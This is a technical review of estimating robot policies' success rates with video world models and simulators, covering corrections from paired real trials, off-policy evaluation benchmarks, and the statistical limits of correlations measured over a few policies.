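Suppose a video model replaces the simulator, and 1,000 generated trials have an average success rate of 0.70. On 50 other starts, each tried both in the model and on the real robot, the success rate is 0.72 in the model and 0.58 on the robot. The correction is 0.58 − 0.72 = −0.14, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.14 = 0.56. This is slightly below the robot's 0.58 because the model's success rate was 0.02 higher on the 50 paired starts than on the other 1,000.

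The estimate adds the model's average once and subtracts it once. If all the starts come from the same distribution, these two terms cancel on average, so the estimate of the robot's true success rate is unbiased. It also corrects for the success judge's errors on generated video, provided that people score the real trials correctly.

The uncertainty depends on how often the outcomes agree. Suppose that both attempts succeed from 28 starts, both fail from 13, only the model's succeeds from 8 and only the robot's succeeds from 1. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 0.058, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.67. The 50 real trials alone would give a standard error of 0.070, so combining them with the generated trials is as informative as running about 71 real trials. The 1,000 generated trials alone would give a much narrower interval, from 0.67 to 0.73, but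 it would describe only the model.

### How many real trials a model can replace

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ that determines how much the model contributes:

$$\hat V_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

$\bar Y$ is the average real outcome, and $\bar f_n$ and $\bar f_N$ are the model's averages on the paired and additional starts. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. If there are so many generated trials that $\bar f_N$ has almost no sampling error, the variance is

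$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_\lambda)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2-2\lambda\rho_{Yf}\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and generated outcomes, and $\rho_{Yf}$ is their correlation over paired starts. The variance is smallest at $\lambda=\rho_{Yf}\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho_{Yf}^2)}{n},\qquad n_{\text{equivalent}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho_{Yf}^2}$$

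With a correlation of 0.8, 50 real trials combined with the model's rollouts are worth about 139 real trials alone (50/0.36). At three minutes per trial, the extra 89 would take about four and a half hours of robot time. Generating 1,050 rollouts takes about 25 hours on an H100 at the rate Jeon and colleagues reported. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 trials are worth only about 67.

With λ fixed at 1 and equal variances, a correlation of 0.8 makes the corrected estimate from the 50 real trials as precise as an estimate from 125 real trials alone. Below a correlation of 0.5, this correction makes the estimate less precise than using the real trials alone. Tuning λ avoids this by giving an uninformative model a weight near zero.

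A correlation of 0.8 can also be hard to reach. In the example with rates of 0.72 and 0.58, the correlation is 0.64 and could not exceed 0.73, because at least seven of the model's predicted successes must have been failures in the real trials.

Randomness on the real robot also limits how much a video model can help. Suppose a policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time from half of the starts and 30 per cent from the rest. Even a perfect video model would generate some successes where the real attempt fails, and the correlation between single outcomes would be only 0.375. Averaging many generated rollouts from each start raises the correlation to 0.61, so the corrected estimate from 50 real trials is as precise as one from 80 real trials alone, instead of 58. No model can do better without information about each real attempt beyond its start.

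The correlation in these formulas is across trials of one policy. Most video evaluators report the correlation across policies, which can be high even when the model can't predict individual trials. For example, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests the video model HF-WM on six policies, using the same 90 sessions for each. The estimated and real success rates have a correlation of 0.983. That number doesn't belong in the formula, where it would make 50 real trials worth nearly 1,500. A model could match all six success rates exactly without predicting which starts lead to success. It would rank the policies correctly but wouldn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

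### Measured savings with a physics simulator

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on two policies, using a real Franka arm and a physics simulator. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. The second was π₀, trained further to put seven kinds of object in a box. They gave partial credit in both real and simulated trials, for instance 0.5 for a successful grasp.

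Averaging 20 simulated runs from positions within a 2-centimetre square around each real starting position made the simulated score less noisy. The table gives averages over 100 random selections of 60 paired trials. The saving is relative to reaching an equally narrow interval with real trials alone.

| Policy | Correlation across trials | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
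|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The variances suggest that, with unlimited simulation, the tomato policy's 60 paired trials should be worth about 116 real ones, but a saving of 25 per cent makes them worth only about 80. Part of this gap is probably due to the intervals, which are valid for any number of trials and have to allow for the wider range of the corrected scores.

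The last row shows that a simulator can be nearly right on average but useless for correction. π₀ scored 0.98 on the robot and 0.93 in the simulator from these three positions. Almost every real attempt succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the few failures.

*Sim2Val* (2025) uses paired trials in a similar way for self-driving cars and four-legged robots, and reports needing markedly fewer real samples. It uses control variates, which also subtract a correlated quantity to reduce variance. Badithela and colleagues warn that its intervals have no guarantee for small samples. In their tests, the share of intervals that contained the true value sometimes fell as they added simulations.

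Other work relaxes the need for matched trials. *X4Val* (2026) trains a surrogate network when the real and simulated trials do not share starting conditions. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) treats the problem as a series of bets. In one example, it estimates a robot's pick-and-place accuracy using synthetic distributions instead of a simulator.

### What the correction requires

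The paired starts have to be a random sample of the situations the robot will meet in deployment. If the operator chooses 50 tidy tables, the correction reflects the model's error only on tidy tables. The additional generated starts must come from the same distribution, or the model's two averages no longer cancel.

Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this condition because they did not have thousands of real objects with matching 3D models. Most of their additional simulated objects came from a public collection. π₀ averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.772 on the additional ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. If the 120 real objects represent the deployment distribution, as Badithela and colleagues assume, part of this gap is probably a bias that more simulation would not remove.

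The paired trials must also be new to the model, or the correction will be too small.

Each policy needs its own correction because the model's error depends on the policy. In the tests of DreamTrue by Li and colleagues, the line fitted to the baseline's estimates was $\hat V=0.919\,V+0.087$. On this line, the baseline overrates a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time by 8 percentage points, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time by only 1 point. A correction learned from a strong policy would therefore leave most of a weak policy's overestimate. Correcting 20 candidates with 50 paired trials each would take 1,000 real trials, so a laboratory may prefer to discard the worst policies using the model alone and save the real trials for the finalists.

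### Video models as the imperfect simulator

No published robot evaluation appears to have applied this correction to a video model. Badithela and colleagues name it as future work and say researchers should first measure how well paired outcomes correlate. Video models suit this correction because they can start from a photograph and don't need a 3D model of every object. A laboratory could photograph 1,000 real scenes, run the video model on all of them, and run the robot in only 50.

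The correlation between generated and actual outcomes across 240 attempts in a simulator is roughly 0.80 for DreamTrue and 0.67 for Ctrl-World, calculated from the counts that Li and colleagues published. These figures combine four policies and three tasks, so they partly reflect differences in average success, and the correlation for a single policy may be lower.

They also come from replaying recorded actions, which makes the model's task easier. Replay can't provide the additional generated trials, because each replay needs a real attempt that has already been recorded. HF-WM's test also gives the model the policy's action sequence. For the correction, the policy has to choose its actions inside the video model on both the paired and the additional starts.

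Ma and colleagues ran PiL-World this way and paired its rollouts with real attempts. They report success rates for each task, but the correction depends on how often the paired outcomes agree. Researchers who already have such pairs could calculate the correlation without new robot trials by counting, for each policy, how often both the rollout and the real attempt succeed, both fail, or only one succeeds.

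## How accurate the estimates have been against known results

Correcting a model's estimates with paired trials works however wrong the model is, but the trials take robot time. A laboratory can skip them only if the uncorrected estimates are accurate enough. Researchers have measured that accuracy by estimating the values of policies that they could also run many times, usually in a simulator, and comparing the estimates with the results.

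### Benchmarks from 2019 to 2021

Cameron Voloshin and colleagues compared estimators in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Fitted Q-evaluation was among the most accurate methods in that study and in the 2021 benchmark by Fu and colleagues. Some of the tasks in the 2019 study used images, but Deng and colleagues point out that these came from Atari games and gridworlds, which are visually much simpler than a robot's workspace.

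*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan et al., 2019) tested off-policy evaluation on robot grasping from camera images. Importance sampling and learned dynamics models both performed poorly. The paper instead scores a policy by how well its Q function separates good actions from bad ones, where an action is good if success is still possible after it. By this definition, every action in a successful attempt is good, while a failed attempt may contain both kinds. A Q function scores well if it gives the known good actions higher values than it gives logged actions in general. The score can rank policies, but it does not estimate their success rates.

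That result was an early warning about evaluating policies inside models of images. The warning may no longer apply, because the video generators of 2026 are much larger and were trained on far more data.

The benchmark by Fu and colleagues provides fixed logged data and policies whose values are known, so researchers can compare estimators on the same problems. Its results show that a model-based estimator can outperform fitted Q-evaluation when the model receives the full state instead of images.

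### Nine control tasks

Zhang and colleagues used this benchmark to compare two dynamics models, the standard Gaussian network and their own model, which predicts the dimensions of the next state one after another. The nine simulated tasks include swinging up a pole on a cart, making a humanoid run, and inserting a ball or a peg with a robot arm. The states have 5 to 67 dimensions, and the logs contain 40,000 to 3 million transitions. Four learning algorithms with varied settings produced the target policies, which ranged from poor to good. The published standard errors suggest 70 to 100 policies per task.

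The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true values for five of the tasks. The version of fitted Q-evaluation used here learns the whole distribution of returns.

| Task | Importance sampling | Fitted Q-evaluation | Gaussian model | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | −0.23 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Running cheetah | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Finger turning an object | −0.45 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
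| Swimming fish | −0.17 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Running humanoid | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Over all nine tasks, the sequential model had the best median rank correlation, regret and absolute error. The Gaussian model did worse than fitted Q-evaluation on all three. Its median rank correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.55 for a doubly robust estimator and −0.17 for importance sampling. The Gaussian model assumes that the dimensions of the next state are independent, and this seemingly harmless assumption was enough to determine whether the model-based approach did better or worse than fitted Q-evaluation.

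The size of the advantage depends on the measure. On the cheetah task, the sequential model ranked policies only slightly better than fitted Q-evaluation, but its average absolute error was 4.6, against 36.5. (Rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.995, so no value can exceed 200.) On the finger task, fitted Q-evaluation was better by every measure, with an absolute error of 10.2, against 22.9 for the sequential model, and a normalised regret at 5 of 0.10, against 0.63.

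The sequential model failed at inserting a ball, where its rank correlation was negative, so a laboratory that trusted those estimates would have tended to prefer the worse policies. There was no sign of this failure in the held-out data. The log had 1.5 million transitions, and the sequential model's loss on held-out ones was −5.62, much better than the Gaussian model's −4.74. Contact between objects may have caused the failure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the rank correlation was not negative for inserting a peg, which also involves contact.

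Zhang and colleagues also examined how well held-out likelihood predicts accuracy. On each of four tasks, they evaluated the policies with all 96 models they had trained, 48 of each kind. Estimates from models with a low loss generally correlated well with the true values, but among models with a high loss, the loss was a poor predictor of accuracy. Held-out likelihood can help a laboratory reject poor models, but the ball task shows that a good likelihood on logged data doesn't guarantee a good ranking of other policies.

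Choosing the sequential model took 48 training runs per task, but Zhang and colleagues could then use it for every policy, without fitting a separate Q function for each. Combining the four best models improved the estimates somewhat.

### Fitted Q-evaluation against three video models

Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison with camera images in 2026. Their method, RoboFQE, builds its Q function on DINOv3, a vision network trained on unlabelled images. A separate vision-language model labels each recorded attempt as a success or failure. After training on LIBERO demonstrations, this model correctly labelled 97.4 per cent of the partly trained controllers' attempts.

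Deng and colleagues compared RoboFQE with WorldGym, Ctrl-World and Cosmos 2.5-AC, a version of Nvidia's Cosmos video generator that takes robot actions as input. They trained each of these three further on the same 750 recordings per LIBERO suite that RoboFQE used. They then estimated the value of one policy per suite with γ = 0.99. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true value.

| LIBERO suite | Horizon | RoboFQE | Cosmos 2.5-AC | Ctrl-World | WorldGym |
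|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 24.2 |
| Object | 280 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| Goal | 300 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 50.0 |
| Long | 520 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 58.8 | 69.2 |

Deng and colleagues think errors built up over the longer rollouts, but the results fit poorly with a constant rate of build-up. For Cosmos 2.5-AC and Ctrl-World, the error did not grow between 220 and 300 steps. If Cosmos had the same chance of ruining an attempt at every step, and this produced an error of 8 per cent after 300 steps, the error after 520 would be about 13.5 per cent. The measured error was 54 per cent. Either the video deteriorates faster as a rollout continues, or something else about the Long suite makes it harder.

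Discounting may be part of the answer. The policy succeeded in 43 per cent of episodes on the Long suite, but its value was only 0.029 because a typical success came after about 270 steps. A video model could predict every outcome correctly and still underestimate this value by 54 per cent, or 0.016 in absolute terms, if its successes came 78 steps too late (0.99⁷⁸ is about 0.46). A laboratory interested in how often the robot succeeds would not consider that delay a serious mistake.

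There is a separate reason to be cautious about WorldGym's column. When Quevedo and colleagues tested WorldGym with a different policy, OpenVLA, and without discounting, its errors relative to the simulator were 24.2, 22.2, 50.0 and 66.0 per cent on the same four suites. The first three are within a tenth of a percentage point of the new figures, even though the policy, measure and training all differ. This may be a coincidence, but someone should repeat the WorldGym comparison before anyone relies on it. The other two video models' results don't have this problem.

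Much of RoboFQE's accuracy comes from its pretrained vision network, DINOv3. When Deng and colleagues replaced it with a smaller network trained from scratch, the error on the Long suite rose from 5.6 to 32.1 per cent. Adding recordings from the other three suites reduced that to 15.5 per cent, presumably because the smaller network needed more images to learn from. With DINOv3, the additional recordings changed the error by at most 2 percentage points on any suite, and increased it on Goal.

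### Chains of tasks and a real robot

A second experiment gives better evidence of error growth because it had no discount. CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which a robot has to carry out a chain of five instructions. Deng and colleagues evaluated one vision-language-action policy, X-VLA, on 20 fixed chains. The recordings came from three environments, and the test was in a fourth. The table gives the share of chains in which the robot completed at least the stated number of tasks.

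| Tasks completed | Simulator | RoboFQE | WorldGym | Cosmos 2.5-AC | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| At least 2 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| At least 3 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| At least 4 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| All 5 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The estimates from Cosmos 2.5-AC and Ctrl-World were almost exactly right for the first task. In the simulator, about 95 per cent of the robots that completed the first task also completed the second. In the two video models, only 43 and 53 per cent did, and about 20 per cent of those completed the third. Since a constant error rate would have reduced success by the same proportion at each task, the increasing losses suggest that each task started from worse images than the one before.

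RoboFQE also underestimated performance on long chains of tasks, predicting an average of 3.61 completed tasks compared with 4.32 in the simulator. Deng and colleagues explain that a robot reaches the later tasks only after completing the earlier ones, so the data contain fewer examples of the situations in which the later tasks begin. A Q function doesn't have to generate images, but its accuracy still depends on how well the data cover such situations.

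The third experiment used a real SO-101 arm that stacked coloured blocks. The log contained 150 demonstrations and 100 attempts by a controller that was not under evaluation. Deng and colleagues ran each target policy for 100 episodes on each of three tasks and recorded the outcomes by hand. The success rates were 58.5 per cent for SmolVLA, 81.0 per cent for π₀.₅ and 33.0 per cent for a simpler imitation policy. The table gives the error relative to the true value, with 95 per cent intervals from three training runs.

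| Estimator | Relative error (%) | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFQE | 7.5 ± 5.0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Ctrl-World | 10.3 ± 10.2 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| WorldGym | 17.8 ± 10.9 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Cosmos 2.5-AC | 24.5 ± 17.1 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

RoboFQE had the smallest error, even though its success labels were only 83.3 per cent accurate because Deng and colleagues had not adapted the labelling model to these tasks. But the intervals are too wide to show that it was more accurate than Ctrl-World. The experiment weakens the case that length alone causes the large errors on LIBERO's Long suite. The real attempts took about 500 steps on average, close to the Long suite's limit of 520, yet the video models' errors were 10 to 25 per cent, compared with 54 to 69 per cent on the Long suite. The real-robot test used no discount, which supports the suspicion that discounting inflated the LIBERO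 figures.

### Limits of the RoboFQE comparison

The error figures for LIBERO and CALVIN come from only five policies, one per LIBERO suite and one for CALVIN. The LIBERO policies learned from the same demonstrations that made up most of the log, and the attempts added to it came from partly trained controllers of the same design. This favours RoboFQE, because a Q function is most reliable for actions close to the recorded ones.

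RoboFQE overrated a random policy that Deng and colleagues added to a set of three trained policies. On the Spatial suite, it estimated the random policy's value at roughly 0.18 to 0.25, depending on the task, while one trained policy had a true value of 0.203. Adding the random policy lowered the correlation between estimated and true values from 0.93 to 0.54 and raised the MMRV from 0.02 to 0.27. The video models could not be tested on the same set because its trained policies need joint angles as input. But WorldGym made a similar mistake with the noisy versions of OpenVLA, so neither kind of estimator looks reliable for policies that behave very differently from the data.

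Both kinds also need recordings of failures. With only the 50 demonstrations per task, RoboFQE's error rose to between 19 and 31 per cent, and the errors of the two video models tested exceeded 100 per cent on several suites. Since values here can't be negative, an error above 100 per cent means the estimate was more than twice the true value. The 25 imperfect attempts per task therefore made more difference to the video models than to RoboFQE.

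A few hundred recordings is also little data for adapting a video generator. The recordings covered every task in the experiments, so the comparison did not include new tasks. Deng and colleagues say they have not established whether RoboFQE can rank policies on new tasks, or how it would compare with large pretrained video models on them. Fitted Q-evaluation would have no recorded successes or failures on a new task to learn values from, so the video models may well have the advantage.

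The video models were also at a disadvantage because a vision-language model judged the videos they generated, and each of its mistakes directly changed the estimate. RoboFQE used its labelling model only on real recordings, which are easier to judge.

### What a correlation over a few policies can show

Supporters of video evaluators usually cite correlations with real success rates, many of them above 0.9. Most of these correlations cover fewer than ten policies. A standard way to calculate their uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation $r$ over $n$ policies into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

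$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r=0.9$ and five policies, $z$ is 1.47 with a standard error of 0.71. The 95 per cent interval for $z$ runs from 0.09 to 2.86, which converts back to correlations from 0.09 to 0.99. The interval narrows with more policies, as the table shows.

| Number of policies | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
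| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 80 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used is close to the last row, while robot evaluations mostly fall in the first three. If the correlations in the SO-101 experiment were computed over nine policy-task pairs, the interval is 0.59 to 0.98 for RoboFQE's correlation of 0.90 and −0.26 to 0.87 for Ctrl-World's 0.49, so the two overlap.

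These intervals assume that the policies are independent draws from some larger population. Checkpoints from one training run resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent policies would. Developers can also select for a high correlation without meaning to. An evaluator whose estimates are unrelated to the true values reaches a correlation of 0.9 over five policies about 2 per cent of the time. If a developer tries ten such evaluators and reports the best, the chance rises to about 17 per cent.

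The spread of the policies matters as much as their number. Suppose the true success rates have standard deviation τ and the evaluator's errors, which are unrelated to those rates, have standard deviation σ. The expected correlation is then roughly

$$r\approx\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

An evaluator with errors of σ = 0.08 has a correlation of about 0.95 over policies that range from very poor to very good (τ = 0.25), but only about 0.53 over policies of similar quality (τ = 0.05). Developers often need to compare policies of similar quality, such as two late versions of the same controller.

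### Correlations with real robots

The published test of WorldGym by Quevedo and colleagues covers three policies, whose real success rates on the 17 Bridge tasks come from earlier published trials. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, WorldGym ran one rollout from each of ten starting images per task, and GPT-4o judged each rollout five times. An online summary of the Quevedo paper gives a Pearson correlation of 0.78.

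That figure must have been calculated over something finer than whole policies, probably the 51 policy-task pairs. The three overall success rates have a correlation of 0.99 with WorldGym's estimates. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because OpenVLA did far better than Octo and RT-1-X, which were nearly tied. If WorldGym had swapped its estimates for the two weak policies, the correlation would still have been 0.98. The errors are more informative than the correlation. All three estimates were within 4 percentage points of the real rate, which is good evidence that they were accurate for these policies and short tasks.

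*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes an evaluator that Google's Gemini Robotics team built on the company's Veo video generator. The team tested eight checkpoints of its own policies on five tasks for a two-armed robot. Deng and colleagues report that the comparison used over 1,600 real trials. That is about 200 per checkpoint, enough to measure each real success rate with a standard error of at most 0.035. It is one of the largest sets of real trials used to check a video evaluator. But all eight checkpoints came from one developer, so the result may not extend to other developers' policies.

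In *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models*, Wei-Cheng Tseng and colleagues (2025) started from Nvidia's Cosmos generator and added rollouts from robot policies to its training data. Without these rollouts, the model could not generate believable failures. Cosmos 2.5-AC follows their method, so the LIBERO results provide an outside test of it. On the three shorter suites, Cosmos 2.5-AC's estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.84 with the true values. Deng and colleagues compared four checkpoints per suite, all from the same training run, so the errors of about 8 per cent on those suites are stronger evidence than the correlations.

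*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a correlation of 0.983 between HF-WM's estimates and real results over six RoboArena policies. The 95 per cent interval is 0.84 to 0.998, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. People labelled the outcomes of the 90 real sessions for each policy, and GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The estimated success rates were wrong by 2.4 percentage points on average. The only ranking error was an estimated tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

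If a laboratory tested the same policy in two separate sets of 90 real sessions, chance alone would typically make the two measured success rates differ by 5 or 6 points when the true rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. HF-WM's average error was smaller, at 2.4 points. This was possible because HF-WM replayed the actions from each real session, and those actions reveal part of the outcome. This result therefore doesn't tell us how accurate HF-WM would be in a closed loop.

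A separate experiment used HF-WM while a policy was acting. On the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90, π₀.₅ proposed four short action sequences at each decision, HF-WM generated a video of each, and a reward model chose the best. The success rate rose from 27.8 to 30.0 per cent, which matches 25 and 27 successes in 90 attempts. If there was one attempt per task, the gain could easily be due to chance. Choosing between actions is harder than ranking six policies, because each choice depends on single predictions rather than an average over 90 sessions.

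Two other evaluators have shown similar correlations on RoboArena. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* presents WorldArena, which is separate from the video-quality benchmark of the same name. Over eight policies and 4,188 generated rollouts, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 (95 per cent interval 0.94 to 0.998) and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. A vision-language model judged the videos using a scoring guide meant to keep video faults from affecting the scores. The design and number of rollouts are so close to those of RoboWorld, by Jeon and colleagues, that the two are probably versions of the same work rather than independent confirmations.

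Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, an article by a company that sells video models, reports a correlation of 0.986 and an MMRV of 0, with people judging the generated videos. These figures cover only the RoboArena policies that also appear in a test of PolaRiS, a simulator built from scans of real scenes, which had a correlation of 0.98. Over all eight policies, Runway's judges correctly identified the best and the worst, which a random ordering would do one time in 56. They put some of the other six in the wrong order, and Runway says that these performed similarly. An evaluator that can separate good policies from bad ones but not close competitors would be expected to produce this pattern. Runway says that it tested the ranking of policies, not the accuracy of their success rates.

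HF-WM, WorldArena and Runway's model all take their real results from RoboArena, and their sets of policies probably overlap. Their three correlations above 0.98 are therefore weaker evidence than correlations from three separate experiments would be. If the leaderboard's policies are easy to tell apart, all three correlations will be higher. A harder test would be to run all three evaluators on new policies with similar success rates and check the estimated rates as well as the ranking.
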